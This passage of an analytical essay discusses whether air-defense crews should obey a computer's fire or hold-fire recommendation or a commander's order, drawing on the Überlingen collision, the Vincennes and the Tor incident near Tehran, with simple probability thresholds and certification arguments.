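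People who accept that weapons will act faster than their operators tend to rely on testing. Technology and Society argues that people exercise the most meaningful control beforehand, when they decide which targets a weapon may attack and under what conditions. Designers would have to prove that an autonomous weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances, and if one could do this, there would be an obligation to use it. The article also calls for ending the American practice of protecting manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly calls for certification before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system is likely to fail.

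This closely resembles aviation, where pilots can obey at once because others did the checking years before. But *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* itself says that engineers don't yet know how to predict when image-recognition software will make a mistake, so its remedy depends on tests that, at least in 2019, did not exist. Air-defense systems that follow fixed rules on speed and height are easier to certify than systems that learn from data.

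*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* raises the further problem that a laboratory reliability figure means little unless we know who uses the weapon and where. It also argues that machine and human reliability can't be compared directly. The table of base rates supports the first point, since the same computer was right 1 percent of the time in one setting and 92 percent in another. A certificate would have to state the conditions under which it applies, and someone would have to notice when those conditions changed.

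The ICRC says standards for human control of weapons should be at least as strict as those for civilian machines. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that it is not expected to happen in the working life of all aircraft of a type, and no single failure may cause one. Existing air defenses would struggle to meet this standard. A single forgotten realignment misled the Tor crew near Tehran, and apparently nothing on the vehicle alerted them to the mistake.

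### A rule that the enemy can read

The precedence rule works partly because it is public. Each crew can expect the other to follow its RA, and pilots know that the law supports them if they obey. A navy could write an equally clear rule for its own crews, but publishing it would show an enemy exactly what speed, height or transponder code makes the ship fire or hold. If the navy keeps the rule secret, an airliner's crew won't know a rule their lives depend on. As a compromise, the navy could publish what civilians must do, such as which areas to avoid and which frequency to answer, and keep the firing criteria secret.

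The exceptions are also harder to keep narrow in air defense. A pilot may disregard an RA that would endanger the aircraft, and can usually tell when this applies. An operator's main reason for refusing a command would be doubt about who is on board the aircraft, and such doubt is normal near an air route, so the exception would cover most cases there.

Over empty water or a military base, a narrow exception might work, in which the crew obeys the command unless there is positive evidence of a friendly or civil aircraft. But the operator must be able to recognise that evidence in seconds. According to Breaking Defense, Hawley, the psychologist who studied Patriot, warned that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Such a crew would seldom use the exception.

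### An order to hold fire

A computer could also order a ship's crew to hold fire when they believe an aircraft is attacking but the data show the aircraft climbing steadily along an air route and giving civilian transponder replies. The Vincennes recorded such data on its tapes while its crew were reporting the opposite.

The formula does not favor an order to hold. A wrong order to hold results in 300 deaths and a correct one saves 200 lives, so the crew should obey if the chance that the order is correct exceeds 300 / 500, or 60 percent. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, under which firing is justified only if the chance of an attack exceeds 40 percent.

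Holding fire can be temporary. If the crew have four and a half minutes, a 20-second hold lets the aircraft come 4.4 kilometres closer, but they can still fire afterward. A shot in those 20 seconds would be much harder to undo. When the aircraft is still far away, obeying a false order to hold does little harm, so the third premise is true again.

The other premises also fit better. The computer had a more accurate record of the aircraft's altitude than the Vincennes crew did. The airliner's pilots want the same outcome, and their transponder helps bring it about. A navy can use recorded civil traffic to test how reliably the computer recognises airliners. A navy could therefore reasonably give such an order precedence over the crew's own reading of the screen, at least while the delay adds little risk.

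An enemy could exploit this rule by imitating an airliner. The hold should therefore lapse when the aircraft releases a weapon or dives toward the ship, or when the last safe moment to intercept approaches. An attacker could still behave like an airliner until then, but would gain less by doing so. An enemy could also exploit a rule that favours firing.

Civilian machines provide a partial model. According to the ICRC, American standards for industrial robots require a manual emergency stop that overrides every other control and stays in force until someone resets it by hand. A stopped robot is usually safe, but stopping can also do harm, so the same standards require that cutting the power not make the robot drop a dangerous load. When a ship has only nine seconds left to intercept a missile, there is no safe way to stop.

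*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes F-16 software that blends the pilot's commands with safe ones, leaving the pilot, or an AI that is flying, with partial control. A weapon could be limited in a similar way instead of being stopped completely. At the base beside the city, the computer could block shots whose debris would fall on houses and leave the operator free to fire in every other direction. The base would have to accept that some drones approaching over the city would get through.

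A stricter version would let a ship fire only if the crew and the computer both judge the target hostile. Suppose the crew wrongly judge 2 percent of innocent aircraft hostile and the computer 1 percent. If their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same innocent aircraft only once in 5,000 cases. But if the crew miss 10 percent of attackers and the computer 5 percent, the ship will fail to fire at 14.5 percent of attackers. That is a good trade near an air route but not during a missile attack. The errors won't be independent if the crew and the computer rely on the same faulty radar or IFF equipment.

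### When a commander contradicts the computer

The closest match to Überlingen is an operator who receives an order from a superior and the opposite recommendation from the computer. For example, a commander might tell a battery by radio to hold fire, and half a minute later the computer might recommend engaging.

Without a rule for conflicting commands, an air defense operator may follow the one that came first or sounded more concerned, and neither timing nor tone is a good reason to fire or to hold. CASTAC suggests that the Tu-154's crew might have obeyed TCAS if they had heard it before the controller. A Russian pilot with the same training said in an interview that the controller's voice sounds intense and the machine's sounds robotic, so of course a pilot would obey the one that seems more concerned.

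However, copying the aviation rule of putting the computer first would be a mistake. An air traffic controller is not the captain's superior, whereas a military commander's order is binding. A battery could give the computer precedence only if a commander had ordered this in advance. The operator would then have two orders from the chain of command, an older, general one to follow the computer and a newer, specific one to hold fire. Normally the operator should follow the newer, more specific order.

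The commander may also know more than the computer, unlike the controller in the final seconds before the Überlingen collision. A commander who orders a battery to hold may know that friendly jets are returning along that path. Suppose the computer's data make an attack and a friendly aircraft equally likely, and commanders are four times as likely to order a hold when the aircraft is friendly. Given a hold order, the probability of an attack falls from 50 to 20 percent, below the threshold for a possible airliner.

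This works only if the commander was responding to the aircraft in question. An order given before the aircraft appeared carries almost no information about it. Operators therefore need to know when the commander gave the order and what the commander could see at the time. Commanders need to see the computer's recommendation as soon as operators do.

If the computer recommends holding fire and the commander orders the battery to fire, the operator should report the conflict and the reason for it while there is still time, much as a pilot reports an RA. A report such as "Civilian code, climbing" takes about two seconds. A commander who then repeats the order knows that it contradicts the computer's recommendation, and why.

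If some ships obey the computer and others obey a commander, they create the same danger as at Überlingen. Suppose two missiles approach two ships. The computer assigns the first missile to ship A and the second to ship B. A commander who hasn't seen this plan orders the reverse. Either plan would cover both missiles. But if A follows the computer and B follows the commander, both ships fire at the first missile and neither fires at the second. A fleet whose ships or allies had different precedence rules would repeat the mistake that aviation authorities made before 2002.

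The rule also has to cover what an operator should do when nobody answers, as happened to the Tor operator near Tehran. A battery near an air route should then hold fire, but a ship with a missile seconds away must be allowed to shoot, because otherwise an enemy could jam its radio to keep it from defending itself.
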